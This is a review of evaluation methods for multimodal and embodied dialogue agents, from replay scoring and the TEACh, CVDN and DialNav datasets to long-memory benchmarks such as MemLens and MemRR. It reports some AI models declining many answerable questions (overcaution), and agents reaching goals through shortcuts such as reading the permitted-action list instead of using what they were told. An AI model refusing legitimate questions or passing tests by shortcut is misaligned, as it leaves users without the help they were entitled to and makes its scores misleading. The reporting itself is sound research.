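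There is less evidence for conversational replies. Li and colleagues report a correlation above 0.83 in a study of 50 items. The judge gave each reply one grade for suiting the user's persona and another for agreeing with the reference. Every system averaged between 3.7 and 4.2 on the persona grade, so the judge has to detect much finer differences than it does with factual answers. A rank correlation also can't show whether the judge grades every reply too high, because adding a point to every grade leaves the order unchanged.

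GPT-4o's replies averaged 4.04 for suiting the persona but only 2.67 for agreeing with the reference, which is the recorded reply. If the persona score is sound, many of its replies suited the user but said something different from the reference. Having a single reference is still a problem with a better judge if the judge has to compare replies with that reference. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

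### What replay scoring leaves out

Even a perfect judge could not tell from replay scoring whether a reply would have annoyed the user, prompted a useful answer or committed the model to a mistake.

Models build on their own mistakes. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested five small open models on series of questions about pictures, presenting each question either alone or with the conversation so far. When the models saw the conversation, one measure of invented content rose by 11.7 percentage points, and their answers covered less of the picture. They tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims. The experiment did not test the models with a correct, human-written history, so some of the effect may come from the longer input.

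Conversation history can also make stronger models less accurate. In *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026), the median accuracy of 13 models was 93.7% when they received the question and the relevant image or recording directly, and 72.3% when they had to find that image or recording through earlier turns. A test of single questions would have overstated what these models can do in a conversation.

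*Thinking While Speaking* (2025) tests voice assistants with the user's recorded turns and gives the model its own previous reply instead of the human assistant's. Errors can then accumulate over the conversation, but the recorded user can't react to them. If the model recommends an Italian restaurant where the human had recommended an Indian one, the user will still ask about the curry.

Li, Held and colleagues (2025) compared fixed tests of voice assistants with live use in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*. They collected 7,500 votes from 484 people. For each vote, a person spoke a request, read replies from two anonymous systems and picked the better one. They then ran the models on 20 existing speech datasets, including MELD. No dataset's ranking of the models agreed closely with the votes (the highest Kendall correlation was 0.33), and all 20 datasets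 together explained 30% of the variation in preferences.

Only two datasets had a significant positive relationship, and one of them asked models to guess the speaker's age, which every model did worse than chance. That relationship looks more like coincidence than a sign of a useful test. GPT-4o did best on the datasets, but people's favorite system was a speech recognizer joined to a small text model. Of 100 explanations the researchers read, 31 mentioned the reply's level of detail and 11 mentioned its accuracy.

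In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), people talked to one of seven voice systems for ten minutes, which gave 776 ratings. The fixed tests did much better this time, with the average score over 40 tasks having a correlation of 0.85 with user satisfaction. Weighting a small selection of test items to predict the ratings raised the correlation to 0.98.

If the 0.85 is a correlation across the seven systems, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. Seven systems is also a very small sample for learning weights. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Gan and colleagues averaged over more tasks and chose them for their relevance to conversation, which could also explain the better result. Users still complained of long-winded replies and robotic voices, which the tests did not emphasize.

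Neither study isolates the effect of replay. Li, Held and colleagues collected votes on single requests, so their users never had to continue from an earlier reply. In both studies, the live requests differed from the test questions in subject as well as format. A cleaner experiment would start two sets of conversations with the same models and the same opening request, let one set run freely and score the other against a recording.

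Replay gives every model the same test, and researchers often choose it for that reason and to save money. The savings can be smaller than they appear. Li, Held and colleagues' study paid participants $2.50 for ten votes, or about $1,900 in total. To run the fixed tests on 18 systems, Gan and colleagues spent $2,400 on access to commercial models and used 1,520 hours on graphics processors.

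## Datasets that join dialogue with actions in simulated homes and buildings

When one speaker acts on what the other says, researchers can score the outcome instead of the wording. For example, they can check whether an agent, here a program that moves around and handles objects, stops in the right room. Embodied dialogue also adds physical action to the text and images of Image-Chat, which partly addresses Sundar and Heck's second complaint, about missing modalities. But an agent can reach the right outcome without using what its partner told it, and in 2022 researchers found that leading agents did this.

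### How people recorded CVDN and TEACh

Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) recorded CVDN, the dataset in *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, by pairing online workers inside photographic scans of 83 real houses. One worker, the Navigator, read a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant" and moved from viewpoint to viewpoint looking for that room. Two to four rooms in the house fitted the hint, so the Navigator had to guess or ask which was the right one. The other worker, the Oracle, saw everything the Navigator saw and could also watch an animation of the next five steps along the shortest route.

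The 2,050 dialogues average about six turns, and the longest has 26. The Oracle always knew where the Navigator was and where to go next, so the Navigator's questions could contain almost no information. In a sample of 100 dialogues, Thomason and colleagues labeled 22.7% of the Navigators' messages as vacuous, such as "Ok, now where?"

*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) collected dialogues about doing chores rather than finding rooms. A worker called the Follower could pick things up, open cupboards, slice bread and turn on taps in a simulated home, but didn't know the task. A second worker, the Commander, knew the task, had a map, could search for any object and saw the Follower's view, but couldn't touch anything. The 12 kinds of task range from watering a plant, with about 6 messages and 52 Follower actions, to preparing breakfast, with 28 messages and 295 actions. Sessions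 average 13.7 messages but probably fewer turns, because a speaker could send several messages in a row.

TEACh contains 3,047 sessions from 4,365 attempts. The total cost was $105,000, or about $34 per session kept. All of the kept sessions ended in success, so a model trained on them gets many examples of mistakes and corrections but none of failed conversations.

People typed their messages in both datasets, so their partners couldn't hear tone of voice or hesitation. Older and much smaller collections, such as the HCRC Map Task, include recorded speech. The person giving directions also has no body in the simulation and can't point at a cupboard, as someone in a real kitchen would. A Commander has to write that it is the third one to the right of the fridge. The Follower selects objects by their position on the screen, without any sense of touch, so weight, heat and grip play no part.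 Neither dataset assigns the speakers a persona.

### Removing sight, language or earlier rounds

A year before CVDN, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) warned in *Shifting the Baseline* that agents in simulated buildings could do well with one of their inputs missing. They tested navigation from a single written instruction and answering questions about simulated rooms, not dialogue. In houses absent from training, an agent that couldn't see reached its goal 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full model and 16.3% for the published baseline, which set off in a random direction. On one set of questions, in which half the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were gray, a model that received only the question was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 19.8% for always giving the most common answer.

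The navigation result depended on the training method. The agents had trained with teacher forcing, which keeps an agent on the recorded route whatever move it predicts. Under student forcing, an agent makes its own moves and learns the best next step from wherever it ends up. With this method, the full model reached 21.8% and the agent without sight reached 13.9%. An agent that has only followed the correct route probably gets little practice in using what it sees to recover from a wrong turn.

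Thomason, Murray and colleagues trained an agent on CVDN with student forcing. In their task, the agent receives the dialogue up to some point and must move closer to the goal room. The table gives its average progress in meters.

| Available to the agent | Houses seen in training | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither view nor dialogue | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Full dialogue, no view | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| View only | 5.72 | 1.74 |
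| View and name of the target object | 5.71 | 1.90 |
| The same, plus the last answer | 6.04 | 2.05 |
| The same, plus the last question and answer | 6.16 | 2.27 |
| View and full dialogue | 5.92 | 2.35 |
| Shortest route (upper limit) | 9.52 | 9.76 |

In houses seen during training, an agent given no dialogue does almost as well as one given the full dialogue, apparently because it has memorized the buildings. In new houses, each added piece of dialogue helps a little, but only the full dialogue gives significantly better results than the target object's name alone. Thomason and colleagues conclude that a longer dialogue history helps.

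The model made more progress toward the goal with the full dialogue history than with only the latest round (2.35 meters versus 2.27), but the difference is not statistically significant. A possible reason is that only about 3.5% of the sampled dialogues contained a message that needed an earlier exchange to make sense. More of them, 14%, depended on where the Navigator had already been, as in "You were there briefly but left", and the model had no record of that.

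*Where Are You?* (Hahn, Krantz and colleagues, 2020) removes the all-knowing helper. One person, the Observer, is somewhere in a building and can walk around. The other, the Locator, has a detailed map that doesn't show where the Observer is, and must find out by asking. The 6,134 dialogues average five messages. Hahn and colleagues then gave a model the map and the finished dialogue, and counted its guess as correct if it was within three meters of the Observer's position. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

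| Input | Buildings seen in training | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Map and whole dialogue | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Map and first half | 50.5 | 46.2 |
| Map and second half | 41.8 | 38.7 |
| Map and dialogue with rounds shuffled | 42.8 | 44.9 |
| Map only | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| Dialogue only | 9.4 | 7.8 |

In new buildings, the model did about as well with the first half of a conversation as with the whole, and the 0.6-point difference is well within the standard error of about two points. Observers tend to first describe the kind of room they are in, then give finer details, such as which side of the sofa they are on. Those details are hard to place without the opening description.

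That doesn't make the second half redundant. Human Locators succeeded 79.7% of the time in the same buildings, so the conversations evidently contained much that the model didn't use. Hahn and colleagues suspect that it handled long inputs badly and couldn't apply the later, finer descriptions to unfamiliar places. In familiar buildings, shuffling the rounds lowered its score by almost 11 points, so the order of the conversation did carry information.

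### TEACh's three tasks

Padmakumar and colleagues set three tasks with their recordings, each giving the agent more to do than the one before:

1. In Execution from Dialogue History, the agent receives a recorded session up to some point, including the Follower's actions, and continues until the next message. To succeed, it must make every task-related change to the room that the human made in that stretch.
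2. In Trajectory from Dialogue, the agent reads the complete transcript before it starts, then does the whole task. It succeeds if the room ends in the right state, for example with coffee in a clean mug.
3. In Two-Agent Task Completion, one program plays the Commander and another the Follower, and they work live.

The first task applies replay scoring to actions. In the second, the agent acts live and its mistakes affect the rest of the task, but the dialogue is recorded beforehand. For example, the transcript contains a Follower's question "knife?" before the agent has started looking for a knife.

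Their first trained agent, the Episodic Transformer (ET), did badly at both tasks. On the first, it succeeded 5.0% of the time in new rooms. A version without the dialogue scored 4.2%, so the conversation added less than one percentage point. A version without visual input scored 2.0%, about the same as acting at random. On the second task, ET succeeded 0.17% of the time in new rooms.

For the live task, Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours writing rules for a pair of programs, which completed 24.4% of sessions. The pair succeeded at making coffee about half the time and never succeeded at making a sandwich. The Commander program sent the Follower program lists of actions to execute, with screen positions, so the pair's successes involved no conversation in the ordinary sense.

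### Agents that copied people's mistakes

Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Copy the Teacher*, examined what TEACh's human Followers did between messages. Some flipped switches unrelated to the task, or picked up an object and put it straight back, out of curiosity, boredom or confusion. In 35.6% of the recorded stretches from new rooms, and 39.0% of those from rooms in the training set, the Follower left a change that the dialogue hadn't called for.

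These unnecessary changes affected the scores. In almost half of the coffee-making stretches, the unnecessary change was to the coffee machine's switch. If the human had left the machine on, an agent that made the coffee and sensibly turned it off would fail the first task. Padmakumar and colleagues had tried to filter out changes that didn't contribute to the chore, but the filter evidently missed many that involved relevant objects.

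Min and colleagues compared three agents. ET learned by reproducing the recorded actions one at a time, a method called behavior cloning. Symbiote and FILM plan in larger steps, such as getting a mug, and leave the individual movements to other components. In new rooms, ET put an object down and immediately picked it up again, or the reverse, in 47.1% of stretches, compared with 28.3% for people, 2.5% for Symbiote and 0% for FILM. ET sometimes repeated such a pair ten times or more.

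A person may put a pan down and pick it up again while working out where to go next. ET learned the movement but not its purpose, so it kept repeating the action. Copying is a less convincing explanation for the other error Min and colleagues counted, handling objects unrelated to the task. Symbiote had not trained on the recorded movements, yet it handled unrelated objects in 30.6% of stretches in new rooms, compared with 20.3% for ET and 13.6% for the human Followers.

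In new rooms, FILM succeeded in 10.2% of cases when continuing from a recorded history, but in only 2.9% when doing a whole task from the transcript. ET's success rate fell from 7.8% to 0.5%. Min and colleagues argue that continuing from a recorded history inflates scores, because some parts of that task leave the agent almost nothing to decide.

A whole task is also simply harder than part of one. The new-room validation set has about 3.5 stretches per session. If FILM succeeded at each stretch independently with probability 0.102, its chance of completing them all would be tiny:

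0.102^3.5 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The actual figure of 2.9% is almost a hundred times higher. Easy stretches probably cluster in easy sessions, and the second task doesn't penalize an agent for failing to reproduce the human's accidental changes. The drop alone is therefore poor evidence of inflated scores. Comparing the two agents is more informative, since ET lost 94% of its success rate and FILM lost 72%. That fits the view that copying movements teaches an agent little about the overall task, although the two agents also differ in other ways.

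### No agent used the answers

Objects in TEACh are often in closed containers, where the Follower can't see them, so it is natural to ask where they are. Min and colleagues picked out the stretches in which the human had taken a needed object from a closed container. These made up 23% of the stretches in familiar rooms and 25% of those in new ones. They then checked whether agents had succeeded in them by using the location given in the dialogue.

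None had, in familiar or new rooms. This result is informative only for ET and FILM in familiar rooms, where they succeeded in 9.0% and 9.6% of these cases, always by some other route. Symbiote failed every case of this kind, and ET and FILM had very few successes to examine in new rooms.

In an example from Min and colleagues, an agent hears that the fork is in the cabinet to the left of the refrigerator but takes a different fork from the table, and the score counts this as a success. The user may have had a reason for naming the fork in the cabinet, such as the one on the table being dirty, though often any fork will do, as when setting the table.

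They advise that researchers stop training agents by imitation and score them on whether they achieve the goal, regardless of the steps they take. This removes the penalty for turning off the coffee machine, but it doesn't solve the problem of the fork and could make it more common by giving agents more freedom. Imitation scoring didn't solve that problem either. The ignored answers came from TEACh's first task, which requires the agent to reproduce the human's changes to the room, and any fork could satisfy that requirement. Min and colleagues say that an ideal score would cover both success and how well actions fit the context, but they leave open how to build one.

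Goal scores can hide other shortcuts. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, studied ALFWorld, a text game of household chores without dialogue. A fixed script solved all 134 games set in new rooms by searching likely places in order and checking only whether the target was there. A trained agent solved 91.8% of them, and still solved 74.6% when they blanked out every description of what it could see. It could get the missing information from the list of permitted actions, which included "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl was there.

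To test whether an agent uses what it is told, they also added a hint about where to find the object, sometimes true and sometimes false. When the hint was false, the agent went to the named place first in every game, and its success rate fell to 64.9%. With true hints, it rose to 99.3%. The agent plainly acted on the hints, which its ordinary success rate could not have revealed. A similar experiment on TEACh would change "fridge" to "microwave" in the transcript and record which door the agent opened first.

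### Embodied dialogue in 2025 and 2026

Scores have improved since 2021 and 2022. The agent in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) completed 31.2% of TEACh's full-transcript tasks in new rooms, compared with an earlier best of 14.5%. It uses the language model GPT-4o to plan the task and to work out what to do when a step fails. Like Min and colleagues, Farag and colleagues avoided the task of continuing from a recorded history because it penalizes an agent for not repeating incidental changes.

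Some of the gain comes from easier conditions. The agent gets the identities and locations of the objects in view from the simulator, so it doesn't have to recognize them from images. When Farag and colleagues gave an older system the same information, its success rate in familiar rooms rose from 12.2% to 17.1%, still less than half their own agent's 36.5%. Their agent also gets another attempt if it has finished its plan but the task is still incomplete. A robot in a home could detect this only by checking or being told. Without the extra attempt, their agent's success rate was 32.0%.

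When an object was missing, the agent searched the places people had mentioned in the dialogue. This matters because TEACh places objects at random, so a potato may be in the garbage bin, where common sense wouldn't suggest looking. Removing this search lowered the agent's success in familiar rooms from 36.5% to 31.5%. The drop probably understates the value of the conversation, because the agent still took its plan from the same transcript. TEACh is still in use, and *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) uses it to test, among other things, whether agents can change their plans as the dialogue changes.

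In *DialNav*, Han, Min and colleagues (2025) objected to the all-knowing Oracle in the navigation dataset CVDN because even a bare "help" could get a perfect answer. In their 2,231 human dialogues, a remote Guide knows the building but must infer the Navigator's position from the Navigator's descriptions. The dialogues average only 1.87 rounds, compared with about three in CVDN, but 46% of the rounds after the first depend on earlier dialogue, as in "now i'm standing in front of those two statues". The contrast with CVDN is large, though the two teams may have used different standards to judge this dependence.

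DialNav tests models live in both roles, so a vague question can lead to wrong directions. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the first models reached the goal.

| Houses | No dialogue | With dialogue | With dialogue, Guide told the Navigator's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 18.2 | 27.0 | 31.4 |
| New (test set) | 12.7 | 11.9 | 17.3 |

Talking helped in familiar houses and slightly hurt in new ones. The Guide misjudged the Navigator's position by about 23 meters on average in both, so these errors alone can't explain the difference. Han, Min and colleagues blame the small amount of training data.

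A year later, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation*, automatically generated 238,000 training episodes. They also changed the training method and improved how the Guide estimates position. On the validation sets, their combined system reached success rates of 58.2% in familiar houses and 29.1% in new ones, about twice the earlier rates.

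In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) put the DialNav environment on a computer screen, with clickable exits and a message box. An agent built on Google's general-purpose Gemini Flash models operated it like any other software. Without tuning for the competition, the agent reached the goal in 65.3% of the official tests and placed third in the 2026 contest. Aggarwal and Welleck also supplied the Guide, a second model with an atlas of the building and previews of routes. A run without the Guide would be needed to measure how much of the 65.3% depends on conversation.

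In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026), two language-model agents tidied a simulated home of which each could see only part. When they could exchange messages, the share of decisions in which both chose the same action on the same object fell by 41 to 93 percentage points, but they completed fewer tasks than silent pairs. The models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old by then, so newer ones may do better. The result also shows why success and coordination are worth scoring separately. Agents can avoid clashes just by agreeing on who does what, but finishing the task may depend on hearing what the other agent has found.

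Newer datasets focus more on when an agent should ask questions, and most replace the human partner with a machine. *VL-LN Bench* (2025) has 41,000 navigation routes with added dialogue and tests agents with a scripted helper. GPT-4o wrote both the ambiguous requests and the clarifying questions for the 2,100 tasks in *Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025). In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), 65 of 241 household tasks are deliberately ambiguous, and the agent must question a simulated user before acting.

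*CIRRA* (2026) adds requests that arrive while the robot is already busy. The transcripts in TEACh's second task can't reproduce this difficulty because the agent reads everything before it starts. In CIRRA, the robot should add "Grab me an apple on your way too" to its list, stop what it is doing if the trash truck is already on the street, and ask a question when someone says only "Toss the old box too."

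## Tests that make the conversation longer

Over hundreds of turns, people give up hobbies, contradict things they said last month and ask about old photographs. A three-turn conversation is too short for any of this, so since 2024 researchers have built long conversations to look for failures that don't show up in shorter datasets. The best models they tested can often find a single detail in a long record, but they do much worse when the answer has changed over time or is spread across several sessions.

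### From one long session to many

Some tests lengthen the conversation by extending a single session. Bei and colleagues list two, MMDU (2024) and MMRC (2025), which average 14.95 and 12.90 rounds per conversation, or about 30 and 26 turns. Each conversation has three or four images. Both tests have longer conversations than VisDial, but neither requires a model to recall anything from an earlier session.

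LoCoMo made the conversation longer by adding earlier sessions. To build it, Maharana and colleagues gave each of two agents a timeline of connected life events to talk about, and people then edited out inconsistencies. Few of the questions about these conversations require the images, so Bei and colleagues built Mem-Gallery.

Mem-Gallery has 240 sessions, averaging 33 turns and about four images each. For some conversations, people outlined a story, language models wrote the text and people inserted the images. Bei and colleagues made the others by grouping single-session MMRC dialogues by topic, then reordering and editing them into a sequence. Because those dialogues were originally separate, the later sessions may build little on the earlier ones.

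The 1,711 questions are of nine types, in three groups:

- Finding and using information: recalling a fact, finding an image, and applying remembered examples to a new case.
- Reasoning: about the order of events, about visual details, and about several people or things at once.
- Handling changes: giving the current version of a fact, spotting a contradiction, and declining to answer when the conversation lacks the information.

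Bei and colleagues tested 13 ways of storing and looking up the conversation, using small models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano. Even the systems that stored the images struggled with reasoning, updates and contradictions.

Low scores on such tests can have mundane causes. In *Omni-SimpleMem*, Liu, Ling and colleagues (2026) had an automated research program improve a memory system over about 50 experiments. The system's F1 score, calculated on the words of each answer, rose from 0.254 to 0.797 on Mem-Gallery and from 0.117 to 0.598 on LoCoMo. The largest gains came from fixing bugs, redesigning parts of the system and rewriting prompts. The final tests seem to have included the conversations used for tuning, which may have inflated the scores. Still, because changes like these can raise scores so much, a low score is weak evidence that long conversations are hard to remember.

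Researchers also disagree about how much Mem-Gallery's images matter. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *MEMLENS* that models can answer most of its questions from text alone, and *M³Exam* (2026) describes its images as mere anchors for a topic. Both papers introduce competing tests.

### The same questions at four lengths

MemLens comes closest to isolating the effect of length. Ren and colleagues wrote 789 questions and placed each one after a record of 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The sessions needed for the answer stay the same, while the number of other sessions grows. The shortest records have about 14 sessions and 20 images, and the longest have 93 sessions and 138 images. At about ten turns per session, that is roughly 140 to 930 turns.

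They built the records in four steps:

1. They chose a fact involving something recognizable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and found a picture of it.
2. They replaced its name in the text with a phrase such as "the bridge shown in" the picture, so a model must recognize the bridge to use the fact.
3. GPT-5.1 played a user and Gemini-3-Pro an assistant in a session where the fact comes up in passing.
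4. They placed that session at random among others on related topics, and added ordinary text chats from existing collections.

When Ren and colleagues gave the models only the relevant facts and images, GPT-5.4 answered 93.1% of the questions correctly and Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 89.4%. Without the images, both scored below 2% on the questions designed to use them.

The next table gives accuracy in percent as the record grows. The first six systems are models that receive the whole record. Mem0 and MemOS are memory agents, which store extracts and look up a few of them for each question. Ren and colleagues ran only memory agents at 256,000 tokens, because many of the other models can't accept that much input.

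| System | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.7 | 55.9 | 45.5 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 52.0 | – |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.1 | 53.0 | 52.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 49.6 | – |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.3 | 49.0 | 39.0 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.3 | 44.4 | 32.6 | – |
| Mem0 | 31.8 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.8 |
| MemOS | 30.3 | 30.8 | 31.3 | 29.7 |

Quadrupling the length of the record lowers Gemini-3.1-Pro's score by about two points and Qwen3.5-9B's by almost 18. For Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, the scores by question type don't quite add up to the overall scores, with gaps of up to about two points, so a drop as small as Gemini's is weak evidence that a longer record hurts performance.

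The memory agents' scores stay flat because the agents look up a limited amount of material regardless of the record's length. The scores are also low. Mem0 and MemOS received short captions from an older model instead of the images, and a caption written before anyone asks a question can easily omit the detail needed to answer it. The agents answered only 195 of the questions, so their scores have a margin of error of about six points either way.

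The largest drop in accuracy comes before the curve's first point. The next table compares GPT-5.4's accuracy when it received only the relevant facts and images with its accuracy on full records. The scores in the first column are consistent with a count over all 699 answerable questions, so the columns are comparable.

| Type of question | Relevant material only | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
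|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | 94.3 | 69.5 | 60.2 |
| Combine several sessions | 100.0 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Compare times or dates | 96.9 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| Follow a fact through updates | 75.9 | 47.4 | 43.1 |

Accuracy on questions that combine sessions falls by 72 points before the record reaches 32,000 tokens and by only 6.5 more by 128,000. Part of the first drop comes from presentation, since the first column gives the facts as plain statements and the records embed them in chat. Presentation can't be the main reason, because accuracy returned to between 90% and 100% in a separate test where Ren and colleagues supplied only the complete sessions that such a question needs. These questions draw on three to eight sessions, so adding another six to eleven to make up the shortest record causes most of the drop. A dataset would need a dozen sessions to reveal this problem, but not hundreds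 more turns.

Models lose some points by refusing to answer answerable questions. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 declined 36% of these questions and was right on 73% of those it tried. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about half, which largely explains its overall score of 36.5%. Other models refuse less often as the record grows. GLM-4.6V correctly declined 93.3% of the unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens, but only 30.0% at 128,000. In *MOSAIC*, whose conversations include video and sound, Tsang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that systems with strong scores on answerable questions often failed to refuse unanswerable ones.

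Training a model to manage memory may make this worse. In MemLens, five memory agents built on specially trained models correctly declined to answer 9% to 23% of the unanswerable questions in the shortest records. Mem0 and MemOS, whose underlying models had no such training, declined 77% and 68%. M2A, one of the five, declined 23%, while the model it started from declined 82% when it read the record directly. There were only 22 such questions, but the differences are large. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded correct answers and successful searches but not justified refusals.

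*OmniMemBench* (2026) extends this method to a million tokens and adds sound and video. The relevant sessions make up 57.7% of the record at 128,000 tokens but only 8.9% at a million. Over the same range, the score of a simple system that retrieves ten entries per question falls by only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The added sessions concern unrelated events, which makes them easier to ignore than sessions on similar topics.

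Gemini-3.1-Pro, which read the whole record at 128,000 tokens, scored 0.750 overall, compared with 0.594 for the retrieval system on the same questions. Retrieval was better at finding a single fact (0.980 to 0.816), but Gemini was far better at summarizing (0.642 to 0.205), because a summary draws on many sessions and ten retrieved entries can't cover them. Gemini models also wrote the conversations, which may have raised its score, although full-context models still scored higher when GPT-5.5 rewrote a sample.

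### Facts that change and things that go by several names

LongMP-Bench tests whether a model can keep track of how a user changes over time. To create its 150 users, Li and colleagues started with several real photographs of the same person, pet or belonging, then generated tastes, habits and plans that the user could add, revise or drop. Language models turned each change into a topic and wrote a session about it, including some irrelevant remarks.

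The table gives average grades from 0 to 5 on five of the six question types. GPT-4o and Qwen-VL-Max received the whole conversation. In the last column, Qwen-VL-Max instead used a dated list of facts it had extracted from the conversation, each marked as added or dropped.

| Type of question | GPT-4o | Qwen-VL-Max | Qwen-VL-Max with dated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a detail | 3.72 | 3.89 | 4.07 |
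| Recognize missing information | 4.12 | 4.19 | 4.21 |
| Ignore a misleading remark | 3.59 | 3.85 | 4.09 |
| Say when something began or ended | 2.82 | 2.26 | 3.28 |
| Say what was true on a given date | 2.05 | 1.83 | 2.28 |

The best full-context grade is 3.89 for recalling a detail and 2.05 for tracking what was true on a given date. Grades for tracking fell as the number of changes rose. Models were especially bad at noticing that something had ended, and kept treating a dropped hobby as current. The dated list helped with this, but the grade was still only 2.28.

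Length alone doesn't explain the gap, since the models received equally long conversations for both kinds of question. A question about a detail draws on one session, whereas a tracking question requires finding several statements and putting them in order. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. In MemLens, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 57.3% on single facts and 49.1% on updated ones, a much smaller gap, although the two tests define their questions differently.

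The sixth type of question shows the user's own photo or a lookalike and asks whether it is the same person or object. Qwen-VL-Max was right on 63.3% of the true matches and 84.9% of the lookalikes. With captions instead of photos, it was right on 76.0% of the true matches and 50.7% of the lookalikes. Captions made it more likely to accept a match and much worse at rejecting a false one, because two different people can fit the same description.

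*MemRR* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on conversations in which the same thing keeps getting new descriptions. A plant might first be "this blue pot", then the one on the balcony, and later the one the user pruned. Its 2,271 questions cover ten such histories, which average 20 sessions and 111 images each. The table gives average grades from two language-model judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall grade includes four other types of question.

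| Model | Identify the thing | Follow it over time | Infer a preference | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (text only) | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

As in LongMP-Bench, these newer models are better at identifying something than at following it through time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can process images but scored below a model that can't. This may be because Sonnet 4.6 declined to answer questions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in MemLens.

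The average grade of the full-context models fell from 0.507 to 0.071 as the number of sessions needed to answer a question increased. Questions that need up to 12 sessions are also likely to require counts or long lists, which are harder to get right for other reasons.

The histories average 1.1 million tokens, but each probably has about 930 turns, roughly as many as a MemLens conversation of 256,000 tokens. Lei, Wang and colleagues report about 464 turns, but they probably counted rounds of two turns each, since most of their figures for other datasets are in rounds. Large images probably account for most of the extra tokens. The researchers had to shrink the images to fit a history into the models' limit of a million tokens, which may have blurred details that the questions depend on.

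### Background sights and sounds

People also reveal things that they never mention. A selfie taken at home may show a cat tree at the edge of the frame, or a cat may meow behind a voice message. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds conversations for 20 invented users around such cues. It puts revealing objects in the background of generated images and mixes everyday sounds behind generated speech. Nobody in the conversation refers to these cues, and each preference they reveal recurs in at least three planned events.

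The 2,674 multiple-choice questions have four options each. Some are about people, pets and belongings, and others are about habits or ask for a suitable recommendation. The table gives average accuracy on these questions, in percent. A fourth type, about declining to answer, is separate. For the last row, a system retrieved parts of the conversation by searching text descriptions, then gave the model the original images and sound.

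| Who answered, and from what | Stated or shown clearly | Background only |
|---|---|---|
| People, whole history as text | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| People, whole history with images and sound | 80.2 | 54.2 |
| People, relevant images and sound only | 94.2 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, whole history as text | 76.9 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, whole history as text | 72.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, retrieved parts with images and sound | 79.3 | 51.4 |

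With no history, Qwen3.6-35B scored 25.7% on the background questions, about what guessing would give. Reading the whole history as text raised its score by less than 13 points and GPT-5.4-mini's by about 10.

People who read text scored 82.8%, which Hu and colleagues treat as evidence that the questions are answerable. They blame the models' low scores on losing the cues or failing to find them. However, more detailed image captions raised the models' average on background questions that depend on images from 26.9% to 46.4%, so the ordinary captions must have left out many of the cues. It is hard to see how people could have reached 82.8% from the same text, so they may have read fuller descriptions.

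The second row is a better comparison for an assistant that receives real photos and voice messages. People with the original images and sound scored 54.2%, only three points above Qwen3-Omni. When they received only the relevant items, they scored 87.9%, so they could recognize the cues but mostly didn't notice or remember them among everything else. A short conversation would hide this weakness, which people and models share. It is also debatable whether an assistant should draw conclusions from details at the edges of someone's photographs.

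However, detailed captions lowered accuracy by 16.9 points on image questions that models should have declined to answer because the evidence was insufficient. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra details led models to read too much into irrelevant objects.

### Long records and long interactions

In all of these tests, a model answers questions about a conversation it didn't take part in. In MemLens, for example, GPT-5.4 answered questions about a conversation between GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. In terms of Sundar and Heck's product, the tests greatly lengthen the history but score only one reply at the end. A long interaction would also test the model's choices during the conversation, such as when to ask a question and whether to return to an earlier subject.

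A model may recall a fact when asked about it but fail to use it in conversation. One user in LongMP-Bench gave up climbing after spraining a wrist. A model may answer correctly when asked whether the user still climbs, yet suggest the climbing wall when the user mentions a free weekend. The user's remark doesn't mention climbing, so the model has to infer that the injury is relevant.

LongMP-Bench's second task gets closer to this, though it still uses replay scoring. The user shares a picture that reflects a change in their life, and the model writes the next reply. With the list of dated facts, Qwen-VL-Max's grade for suiting the user rose from 4.01 to 4.16, and its grade for agreeing with the recorded reply rose from 2.69 to 2.88. On the quiz, the same list had raised its grade by a full point for saying when something began or ended. The grades have different criteria, so the comparison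 is rough, but replies don't seem to improve as much as recall.

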